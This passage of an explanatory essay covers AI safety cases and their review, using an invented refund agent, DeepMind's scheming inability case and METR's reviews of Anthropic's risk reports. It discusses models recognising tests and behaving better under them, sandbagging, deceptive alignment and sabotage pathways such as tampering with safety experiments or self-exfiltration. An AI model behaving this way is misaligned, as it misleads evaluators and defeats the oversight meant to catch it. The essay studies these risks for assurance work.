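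The drawback is that the shop learns about a failure only after it has affected someone. That may be tolerable for an error over a £20 refund, which the shop can correct the next day, but it is a bad way to discover that an agent will attack strangers. Grading real conversations also exposes customers' details to reviewers, and rare failures will seldom appear in a sample the shop can afford to grade.

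A third remedy is to measure the difference between test results and field results. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between performance in optimised tests and outcomes with real people. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 2% of test complaints, while reviewers find wrong refusals in 5% of real ones. The agent may be more careful when it recognises a test, but the difference could also arise because real complaints are harder or the reviewers are stricter.

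To separate these explanations, the shop can put 1,000 of the real complaints through the test system, with new names and addresses, and have the same reviewers grade the decisions without knowing which system produced them. If the agent wrongly refuses about 50 complaints, as it did in real use, the original test complaints were too easy. If it wrongly refuses only about 20, something about the test system makes the agent behave better. Test recognition would then be a leading explanation, along with more ordinary ones such as the test system having a more up-to-date order database than the shop.

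## Building a safety case from the evidence

By this point the invented shop has a hazard list, test results and notes on what happens to real customers. To decide whether the refund agent should keep running, the manager also needs a safety case, which connects this evidence to a claim about safety. Its author starts by assuming the system is unsafe and has to convince the reader otherwise.

### What the case has to state first

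Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope and objectives come first, because nobody can test the word "safe" until the author has said what it means. For the refund agent they might be:

- **System:** the current version of the rented model, the shop's prompt and refund policy, the tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, and payment software that caps each refund at £100.
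- **Setting:** the shop's chat window, with about 100,000 requests a month in the usual mix of late parcels and damaged goods.
- **Period:** the next three months, or until somebody changes the model, prompt, policy or tools.
- **Acceptable risk:** a limit for each hazard, such as 10 payments a month to the wrong person.

The manager should set the limits before looking at the evidence, or the limits will drift towards whatever the tests showed. The end date matters because the shop rents its model, and outside suppliers may update a model without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

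The top claim is then that the refund agent will keep every listed hazard within its limit for the next three months. The author splits it into one smaller claim per hazard and looks for evidence for each.

### Two ways to set out the argument

Most authors draw the safety case as a tree, using one of two notations. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a claim is a statement that is either true or false, an argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence, and evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test record. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has similar parts under other names, with extra symbols for background conditions. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

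| Part of the case | GSN | CAE | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author wants to show | Goal | Claim | The agent pays the wrong person at most 10 times a month |
| Why the parts below support it | Strategy | Argument | Tests that resemble real requests put an upper limit on the failure rate |
| Support | Solution | Evidence | Records of 3,000 tests with no wrong payments |
| Background conditions | Context, assumption or justification | Wording of the claims and arguments | The mix of complaints stays the same |

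Writers can also use GSN to mark a goal as undeveloped, meaning that it still lacks support. A small black square, called an assurance claim point, links a step to a separate argument about how far to trust it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts one next to the list of hazards, where whoever writes the safety case has to justify how people drew up the list and why they think it is complete.

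Notation matters less than whether the author fills in the second row of the table. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE template that places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim, a reviewer can't see which assumption to challenge. For the refund agent's 3,000 tests, one such assumption is that the test complaints resembled real ones.

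### The refund agent's case

Here is the whole case in brief. The limits and results are invented, and several results come from the shop's tests in earlier sections.

| Hazard | Limit | Evidence | Is the claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: pays money to the wrong person | 10 payments a month | 3,000 clean tests, so at most 1 in 1,000, or 100 a month | No, the evidence allows ten times too many |
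| H1: pays claims that the policy excludes | 1% of refunds | None | No |
| H2: withholds money that the shop owes | 1% of complaints | Reviewers found wrong refusals in 5% of real complaints | No, the evidence contradicts it |
| H3: reveals a customer's order details | 1 in 10,000 conversations | None | No |
| H4: treats equivalent claims differently | 1 percentage point between groups | Matched pairs showed a gap of 2 points (range 0.5 to 3.5) | No, and it is probably false |
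| H5: keeps deciding after staff learn of a fault | Stops within 5 minutes | In four daytime drills, the agent stopped within a minute | Yes, while staff are on duty |
| H6: leaves a customer using a dangerous product | Sends every such complaint to staff | None | No |

The top claim holds only if every row does, so it fails. The 3,000 tests in the first row checked only who received the money, so an agent that believed every false story and sent each refund to the person who told it would have passed them all. The shop could easily have missed that the top claim fails by presenting the first row as the whole case, since 3,000 tests without a failure sounds impressive.

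Even the first row needs more work. A limit of 10 payments a month is 1 in 10,000 requests, and showing that the agent meets it would take about 30,000 clean tests. Instead, the shop could program the payment software to return money only to the card that paid for the order. The agent could then pay the wrong person only by opening the wrong order. This is probably a better use of the money, because programmers can check a fixed rule much more easily than a language model's judgement.

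The author should also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a part of the case. For the first row, they might include these:

| Defeater | What it undermines | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Testers made 3,000 tests by rewording 300 complaints | The inference from the tests | The limit could be about 1 in 180, or 550 payments a month |
| The automated grader misses one wrong payment in five | The evidence | The limit rises to 1 in 800, or 125 a month |
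| The agent may recognise tests | The inference from the tests | Unresolved until reviewers grade real conversations |
| Fraudsters may share a new trick online | The claim about the next three months | Unresolved, so staff watch the number of refunds per hour |

An unresolved defeater stays in the safety case, where the manager can see it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Assurance 2.0, a method that includes this practice. The person writing the case gives one account of why the claim holds, another of why it might not, and a third of the remaining risk and confidence.

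Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards. In safety engineering, a named risk owner either accepts it or pays to reduce it further. With refunds capped at £100, 100 wrong payments a month would cost the shop at most £10,000, and the manager could reasonably accept that risk. Accepting H2 or H4 is harder to justify, because the manager would be accepting a loss that customers bear.

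### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Developers of general-purpose models can't list every use as the shop can, so they have often argued that a model could not cause serious harm even if it or its user tried. Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe this inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024), along with arguments for models that do have dangerous abilities, such as the argument that safeguards would control them.

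Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument for a model that anyone can use online:

1. Experts identify how a model might contribute to a catastrophe and agree on red lines, meaning levels of ability below which it could not.
2. Evaluators and outside testers check that the model stays below every red line.
3. The developer leaves a margin for later improvements, such as a year of better prompts and supporting software.
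4. Once improvements have used up the margin, the developer writes a new case.

The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, supporting that limit through direct observation would take about 30 million years without such an event. Support for the limit therefore depends on the experts being right about the red lines. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

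The tests in step 2 are also open to doubt. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) lists unsolved problems, including whether evaluators bring out a model's full ability and whether future models might hide it. Trials with people can leave just as much doubt, as the laboratory trial with novices did.

A safety argument can also stop holding as models become more capable. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would commit sabotage. The team had expected to argue separately that the model was not capable enough, that it had no such intention, and that the company would catch it if it tried. The first argument was already dubious for simple sabotage, because without monitoring, models could "do a lot of quite scary things". The team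 was fairly convinced that the model had no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out rare lapses. The third argument depended on monitoring, which was incomplete.

So the team split the problem by hazard instead. It described nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model tampering with safety experiments or copying itself out of the company. It then defended a few dozen smaller claims and wrote a couple of pages on each pathway explaining how those claims together implied that the risk was low. The work took about six months, mostly because staff had to ask hundreds of people what would happen if the model misbehaved in a particular way.

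The shop can make a simpler inability argument for the refund agent. The agent has no tool for changing delivery addresses, so it can't redirect parcels, and the shop can confirm this by reading a list of permissions. It is much easier to show that an agent lacks a permission than that it lacks a skill, but the argument stops holding once somebody adds the tool.

### The BIG argument

An inability argument is about a model, but the harm also depends on where people use it. Habli and colleagues, most of them at the University of York, connect the two in the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. It weighs safety against other values, links technical claims to social ones, and bases both on established safety practice. Four arguments fit together:

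- The ethics argument covers whether benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected.
- The system argument covers whether the whole system, including its staff and monitoring, stays safe both within and outside its intended conditions.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers whether a model trained for one job meets the safety requirements of the system around it.
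- The general-purpose model argument covers whether each dangerous capability is either absent or under control.

The ethics argument at the top rests on one or more system arguments, which rest on model arguments. One of the paper's examples is a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. The emergency services might miss a fire, so the network has to identify 95% of active fires in its images. They might also respond to a fire that doesn't exist, so false alarms must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. This second requirement prevents an engineer from meeting the first by flagging every warm patch of ground.

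For the invented shop, the ethics argument would show that the manager can reduce fraud by making the agent stricter, but only by denying more valid claims from honest customers. The shop would have trouble making the general-purpose model argument because the evidence belongs to the developer. Barrett and colleagues had the same problem when they wrote a safety case for a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They could start from a safety case published by Google DeepMind and an outside review of it, but they found that developers do not currently offer such cases as components that customers can build on.

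Habli and colleagues acknowledge that argument patterns for general-purpose models are at an early stage and that the field urgently needs case studies of real systems. For now, the BIG argument is a good way to notice which parts of a safety case are missing.

### Does the case start too late?

Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases justify a release after the fact, with tests on a finished model. Aircraft engine makers also run tests, such as simulated bird strikes, but only as one step in a longer argument about the design. An equivalent AI case would cover what the developer filtered out of the training data and whether it chose a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The case would continue through monitoring until the developer retired the model.

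Their own example, drawn in GSN, addresses the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each hazard, they call for evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

An example from Habli and colleagues shows why starting a safety case early helps. An AI system for treating sepsis recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers had identified these changes as a hazard, so they modified the training to penalise them, and the rate fell to 8%. If they had first checked dosing just before release, they would have had to justify the 35% rate or start again.

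The criticism is a little unfair to the AI researchers, because Buhl and colleagues, though they focus on deployment, say that safety cases may also help a developer decide whether to begin a training run. Lee and colleagues also describe a technical obstacle, which is that developers discover what a large model can do after they have trained it, whereas an aircraft designer works from a specification. Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety is perhaps one of the hardest aims with frontier models, and suggest concentrating on the products people build with them. The shop's rule about refunding the original card is an example of a design decision at the product level.

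A safety case written after a model is finished can still improve the next system. Anthropic's review found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine pathways. Such findings are a good reason to write a case even for a finished model, and an even better reason to begin the next case before training starts.

### Opponents and advocates

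The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris doubts that safety engineering is the right template at all. An airliner has a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test, and the difficulty is managing them all. An AI product may have few parts, but one of them is a model that nobody fully understands. The risks that developers most want to rule out also involve an adversary, which may be a malicious user or the model itself.

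The refund agent's limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only to ordinary requests. Unlike the weather a bridge must withstand, a fraudster can search for weaknesses by trying hundreds of stories, then reuse the one that works.

One reply to Shlegeris's objection is that a duty to show that risks are acceptably low makes sense for any dangerous product, whether or not it resembles an aircraft. Another is that an author can assume an adversary from the beginning, as Anthropic's planned argument about monitoring did by supposing that the model would attempt sabotage. The evidence then has to shift from failure rates to things like how long skilled attackers tried and how quickly staff could stop a trick that worked. Engineers have less experience with such cases. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and Habli and colleagues want to bring the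 two closer together. The objection therefore seems stronger against borrowing the reputation of safety cases than against using their structure.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers whose task is to explain why a model is safe will reason less honestly about whether it is, especially if the company would release the model anyway. Greenblatt wants companies to instead publish risk reports that set out the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents and interviews with staff.

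Greenblatt also presents the best counterargument. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for it. Sparse evidence counts against release if developers have to prove safety, but in favour of release if critics have to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that a bad case would stop a release.

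Feakins and colleagues answer that safety engineers already call documents that merely confirm a decision "paper safety", and that a proper case gathers evidence of risk throughout development. Their answer describes a good case but doesn't explain why a company under pressure would write one. Even a field with decades of practice produced the flawed Nimrod safety case. Changing the document's title may not help much either, as a reader commented under Greenblatt's essay. Greenblatt proposes a compromise that seems sensible, in which the developer writes a safety case and the risk report includes it with a critique.

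### How safe is safe enough

One established way for engineers to decide how much protection a system needs is to set a safety integrity level, which specifies how dependable a protective function must be. Suppose a boiler without a cut-off switch would overheat dangerously once a year, and its owner can tolerate this only once in 1,000 years. The switch may then fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Industry standards such as ISO 26262 for cars define these levels.

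Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel in the levels that AI developers use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The resemblance is limited because the levels depend mainly on what a model can do and don't specify how often a safeguard may fail. Nobody could calculate that rate the way the boiler's owner does, because nobody knows how often a catastrophe would occur without the safeguard.

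The other approach is to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a principle that underpins British safety regulation. The risk owner must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If wrong payments could cost the shop £10,000 a month, it must add a £500 check that prevents nearly all of them, but it need not spend a further £20,000 on a check that would save the last £100.

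Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear infinite, and they offer ALARP as a way to ease the problem. ALARP does little to ease it, because if the harm is infinite, no safeguard's cost is disproportionate, and a developer can't use the principle to decide when to stop adding safeguards. ALARP is also hard to apply to finite harms when nobody knows the probabilities. A $100 million safeguard against a disaster that would kill a million people saves 1,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each, if it lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000. If it lowers the chance by 1 in a million, it saves one life on average, for $100 million. A regulator would probably demand the safeguard in the first case and excuse the company in the second, but it has no failure data to show which case applies.

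### What developers have committed to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve AI developers with published safety policies in 2025. Such a policy applies to all of a company's most advanced models, while a safety case concerns one system. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must also justify the policy by explaining why a model that complies with it is safe enough.

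Google has one of the more explicit commitments. In Google DeepMind (2025), the company said it would make a model with certain dangerous capabilities generally available only after a corporate governance body had approved its safety case. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still requires approval before external release, but the safety case now supplements a broader assessment of residual risk. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the approval requirement also covers high-risk uses inside the company. It does not require approval before further development, the gap that Feakins and colleagues criticize.

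Google gives no numerical limit for acceptable risk and says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. When judging misuse risk, it considers, among other factors, whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since a new release would then add less risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' models to justify its own releases, and the total risk can keep growing.

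Anthropic has moved towards risk reports. Early versions of its policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company substantially revised the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on risk reports and their external review. Bowman says the company avoided the term "safety case" for its sabotage report because in other fields it implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have.

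The newer reports still look a lot like safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misaligned models with eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Another is that if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A separate claim is that the list of threats is sufficient, much as the shop would have to argue that its list of hazards is. The report's limitations section serves as a list of defeaters, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

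## Reviewing a safety case and auditing the organisation

The company that builds an AI system usually writes the system's safety case and wants to release the system. In the invented shop, a manager who chose the refund agent and promised savings from it is likewise a poor judge of whether to switch it off. An outside reviewer can look for weaknesses in the safety case, and an organisational audit can check whether the staff work as the case assumes.

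### Why authors confirm their own case

The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, the aircraft that caught fire when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traces the failure partly to the assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years. The people preparing the safety case therefore treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left about 40% of the listed hazards open. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, supported sign-off without properly checking the work.

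The safety engineer Nancy Leveson advises reviewers to assume that a system is unsafe and try to show it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) follows this advice to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

An author looking for evidence that supports the refund agent will find 3,000 clean tests. If a reviewer instead asks how the agent could be paying the wrong people without anyone noticing, they may find that the automated grader misses one wrong payment in five. But a reviewer who sets out to find danger can also claim more than the evidence supports, so the author needs a chance to reply.

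### A review procedure

The reviewers of the DeepMind case used Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. An author may support a step with a general theory, but must show that the theory's conditions hold. The rule of three could be such a theory for the refund agent if the shop could show that its tests were independent and resembled real requests.

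A reviewer of the refund agent's case could adapt their steps as follows:

1. Read the case alone. Each reviewer writes down doubts before hearing anyone else's, so that the first confident speaker doesn't steer the group.
2. Pin down the scope. The reviewer asks what decision the case supports, which harms count, which version of the agent it covers and when it expires.
3. Draw the system. The drawing should include the payment software, the order database and the staff who can pause the agent. The reviewer then marks which parts the shop tested.
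4. List the hazards independently. The reviewer does this before reading the shop's list, and investigates anything that appears on only one of them.
5. Check the logic. At each step, the reviewer asks whether everything below a claim could be true and the claim still false. The 3,000 clean tests, for instance, can't support any claim about invalid refunds.
6. Collect the defeaters. For each one, the shop should have an answer, or a named person should have accepted the remaining risk.
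7. Weigh the evidence. The reviewer asks how likely each result would be if the claim were false.
8. Write a counter-case. This is the best argument that the agent is not safe enough, with its own evidence. Here it could begin with the 5% of real complaints that the agent wrongly refuses, five times the shop's limit.

The reviewer then sends the findings to the author, who can answer them or change the system. The review should be stricter when the possible harm is more severe, more people are exposed to it or it is harder to stop. A shop that risks £100 at a time needs less evidence than a company whose model can change software on millions of computers.

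### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's safety case concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company published it in 2025, with results for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It is an inability argument with two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities. It would have to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and it would need at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
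2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities, according to tests.

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in all. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure and the company's decision to publish its tests.

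But they had trouble with the scope. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or meant it as research. The case did not define severe harm, so they defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable condition under which it would expire sooner. Meanwhile, developers keep improving abilities such as planning and awareness of context, because these abilities make products more useful.

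The reviewers also modelled the system themselves, dividing it into eleven components, including the software that assembles the language model's instructions, its memory, its tools, the safety monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind had mainly tested one component, the language model. This weakens the second step of the argument, because the other components can supply part of what the language model lacks. For example, a language model that is bad at working out its situation may not need to if its instructions describe that situation. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the language model lacked both abilities, whereas DeepMind had argued that lacking either one was enough.

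### Two accidents that count against a premise

The first step of DeepMind's argument assumes that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that is true, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional skill at avoiding notice to cause it. DeepMind labelled the support for this assumption "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

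They then looked for counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change to a powerful system got through ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide anything.

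CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and nobody died. The premise as written covers anything that humans do under ordinary oversight, so DeepMind could not defend it by replying that both cases were accidents and that its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. That reply would also leave open whether a saboteur could get a similar change approved by making it look like routine work.

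### What the tests supported

The reviewers judged the test results against narrow claims about how the model performed on DeepMind's tests and broader claims about what it could do in deployment.

| Claim | Hiding its actions | Awareness of its situation |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not reliably show the ability in these tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability at the level that matters in deployment | Weak support | Weak support |

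The drop from moderate to weak again reflects the problem of construct validity. A model might fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the tests cover too little of that ability, or because the researchers didn't give it the tools it would have in actual use. It might also be deliberately performing below its ability, which is called sandbagging, and DeepMind had not ruled this out.

The reviewers found that the argument was incomplete, which does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They held the argument to the standard for a release decision, although DeepMind may have intended it only as research. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

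The doubts that the reviewers pooled from their first reading already included many of the points they later developed. Had they been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case at that stage and asked for the missing information. A review might therefore begin with a short round that checks only the scope and the system model, since there is little point in spending weeks assessing tests before knowing which system the case covers.

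### Keeping a record of doubts

At the end of the project, the reviewers found that they had never followed up on some of their first doubts. One was that the case treats an ability as something a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record that makes such doubts harder to lose. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and arranged them under six questions. This is an invented card for the refund agent:

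| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | The agent may behave better in tests than with real customers |
| When did it arise? | In March, when reviewers found more wrong refusals in real complaints than in test complaints |
| Who raised it? | A support clerk with four years' experience of refunds |
| Why does it matter? | Every limit in the safety case that depends on test complaints may be too low |
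| Where does it apply? | All test results for the current model and prompt |
| How is the shop dealing with it? | Putting 1,000 real complaints through the test system. Still open. Review again after any model update |

The card should also keep objections that the shop has rejected, along with the reasons for rejecting them, so that a later reviewer can check whether those reasons still hold after the shop changes the model. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems and left wider trials with users to future work, so there is little evidence that the cards improve reviews.

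### Can confidence be a number?

A manager may want the reviewer to say that the case is 95% certain. The reviewer can calculate such a figure using confirmation theory, the study of how strongly evidence supports a claim. The reviewer estimates how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false, then divides the first estimate by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

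Suppose a model fails a test of some dangerous skill. A reviewer thinks that a model without the skill would fail 90% of the time and a model with it would fail 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the reviewer began with even odds, confidence that the model lacks the skill rises to 75%. Five independent tests with the same result would give a ratio of 3⁵ = 243 and raise confidence to 99.6%. If the five tests are versions of one test, confidence stays at 75%. If a model with the skill would deliberately fail as often as a model without it, the ratio is 1 and confidence remains at 50%.

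The same five failures can therefore justify anything from 50% to 99.6%, depending on assumptions that the tests can't settle. The reviewers declined to give numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the results applied to deployment at all. They instead used verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and explained that these describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that a claim is true. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for examining it from different angles, but got little direct use from the results.

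Describing confidence in words also has a drawback, because "moderate" may mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another. A reviewer can reasonably give a number when the claim concerns a rate and they can list the assumptions, as with the 94% confidence that the agent pays the wrong person less than once in 1,000 requests. Even in that example, a 5% doubt about whether the tests were independent lowered the figure to 84%. For a claim such as "the list of hazards is complete", a percentage would mostly reflect how confident the reviewer happened to feel.

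The reviewers did not estimate overall confidence in DeepMind's case in words or numbers. They considered doing so premature while the argument still had logical gaps and unanswered defeaters.

### Seeing more and publishing less

The DeepMind reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents. METR had access to far more when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and other non-public evidence. METR warned afterwards that its practices would not be robust to a developer who tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

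A review that METR (2026) published that May shows why a reviewer should judge the conclusion and the argument separately. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and one missing answer was counted as negative in the summary. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

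METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had known only what was in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had published only a verdict of "agree", readers might have thought the survey was sound.

METR's access increased again that autumn. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to about six person-months, one and a half times as much as the DeepMind review. The staff also saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

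The extra access changed what METR could conclude. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

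METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version gave readers much less reason to suspect this.

But the public can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. This is a serious reason, since an account of how to speed up AI research could add to the danger under review. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

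As safeguards, METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether important findings depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered less in an earlier pilot with four companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

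Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. One reason is that this lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can choose a friendly evaluator and few people will notice. Cotra also thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify cleanly, so outside investigators should spend more of their time producing new evidence.

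Anyone can check the DeepMind reviewers' reasoning, but the reviewers could not see how the company used its model. METR could see much more inside Anthropic, but most of its readers have to trust its analysis because they cannot see the unredacted evidence. A second evaluator or a regulator with access to that evidence could repeat the analysis without making confidential material public.

### Auditing the people behind the case

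One of the DeepMind reviewers' three counter-cases was that tests of a model alone can't justify a high-stakes release. The reviewers argued that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about how an organisation works. The refund agent's case similarly assumes that staff watch the number of refunds per hour, which no test of the agent can confirm.

Kroll and colleagues find that organisations often knew about the dangers before a disaster but did not act on them. In their account of the Boeing 737 MAX, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that nobody told pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. An auditor who asked only whether the subsystem had a successful record would have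 received a true but misleading answer.

Other warning signs on their list include permanent rush, a culture in which nobody wants to hear bad news, and symbolic compliance, where people perform safety procedures without reducing any risk. Few managers will admit to these in an interview. The auditor can learn more by taking an assumption from the safety case and comparing records with what staff remember. For the invented shop, that might look like this:

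| Assumption in the safety case | Records to check | Question for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice a jump in refunds | When somebody opened each of the last 20 alerts | What did you do about the latest alert? |
| Staff can stop the agent within five minutes | Night and weekend rotas, drill results | Who would stop it at 3 a.m.? |
| The shop tests every change | Dates of changes and dates of tests | When did a change last go live before its tests had finished? |
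| Staff report problems | Reports about the agent, including closed ones | What happened the last time somebody asked for a delay? |

The auditor should interview clerks without their manager present and include people who work at night. If the manager describes careful checks but the records show that nobody opened 14 of the last 20 alerts, the safety case needs correcting even though the agent hasn't changed. Kroll and colleagues also recommend giving critics a recognised role and rewarding them for it. The last question in the table helps show whether the shop does this.

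The auditor should also find out whether the person who accepts the risk understands it. In their later work on the fictional robot maker, Barrett and colleagues warn that AI tools can now write a convincing safety case that no decision-maker has really understood. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. An auditor might ask the shop's manager what would happen to refunds if the order database stopped updating for a day. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

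Organisational audits have well-known limits. Mökander notes that food safety audits can reduce incidents but never eliminate them, and that an audit can become a box-ticking exercise that creates a false sense of security. Safety auditors also depend on the organisation's active cooperation, so they often struggle to get the evidence they need.

### What makes an auditor independent

QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod, so calling an adviser independent guarantees little. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

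An evaluator that works by invitation may also worry that it won't be invited back if its report is harsh, and Anthropic has already released one model without first submitting it to the UK's institute. Readers of any audit should therefore find out who chose the auditor, who could remove material from the report and whether the company could have refused to take part. A law can strengthen the auditor's position, at least by requiring the company to take part.

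### What audit laws have achieved

New York City has the longest experience with such a law for AI. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check each tool for race and gender bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

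The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold that American employment lawyers often use as a rule of thumb. Unlike a matched-pair test, this comparison does not hold qualifications constant, so a low ratio does not prove bias, and a tool with a ratio of 1 can still be biased if the group it disfavours was better qualified.

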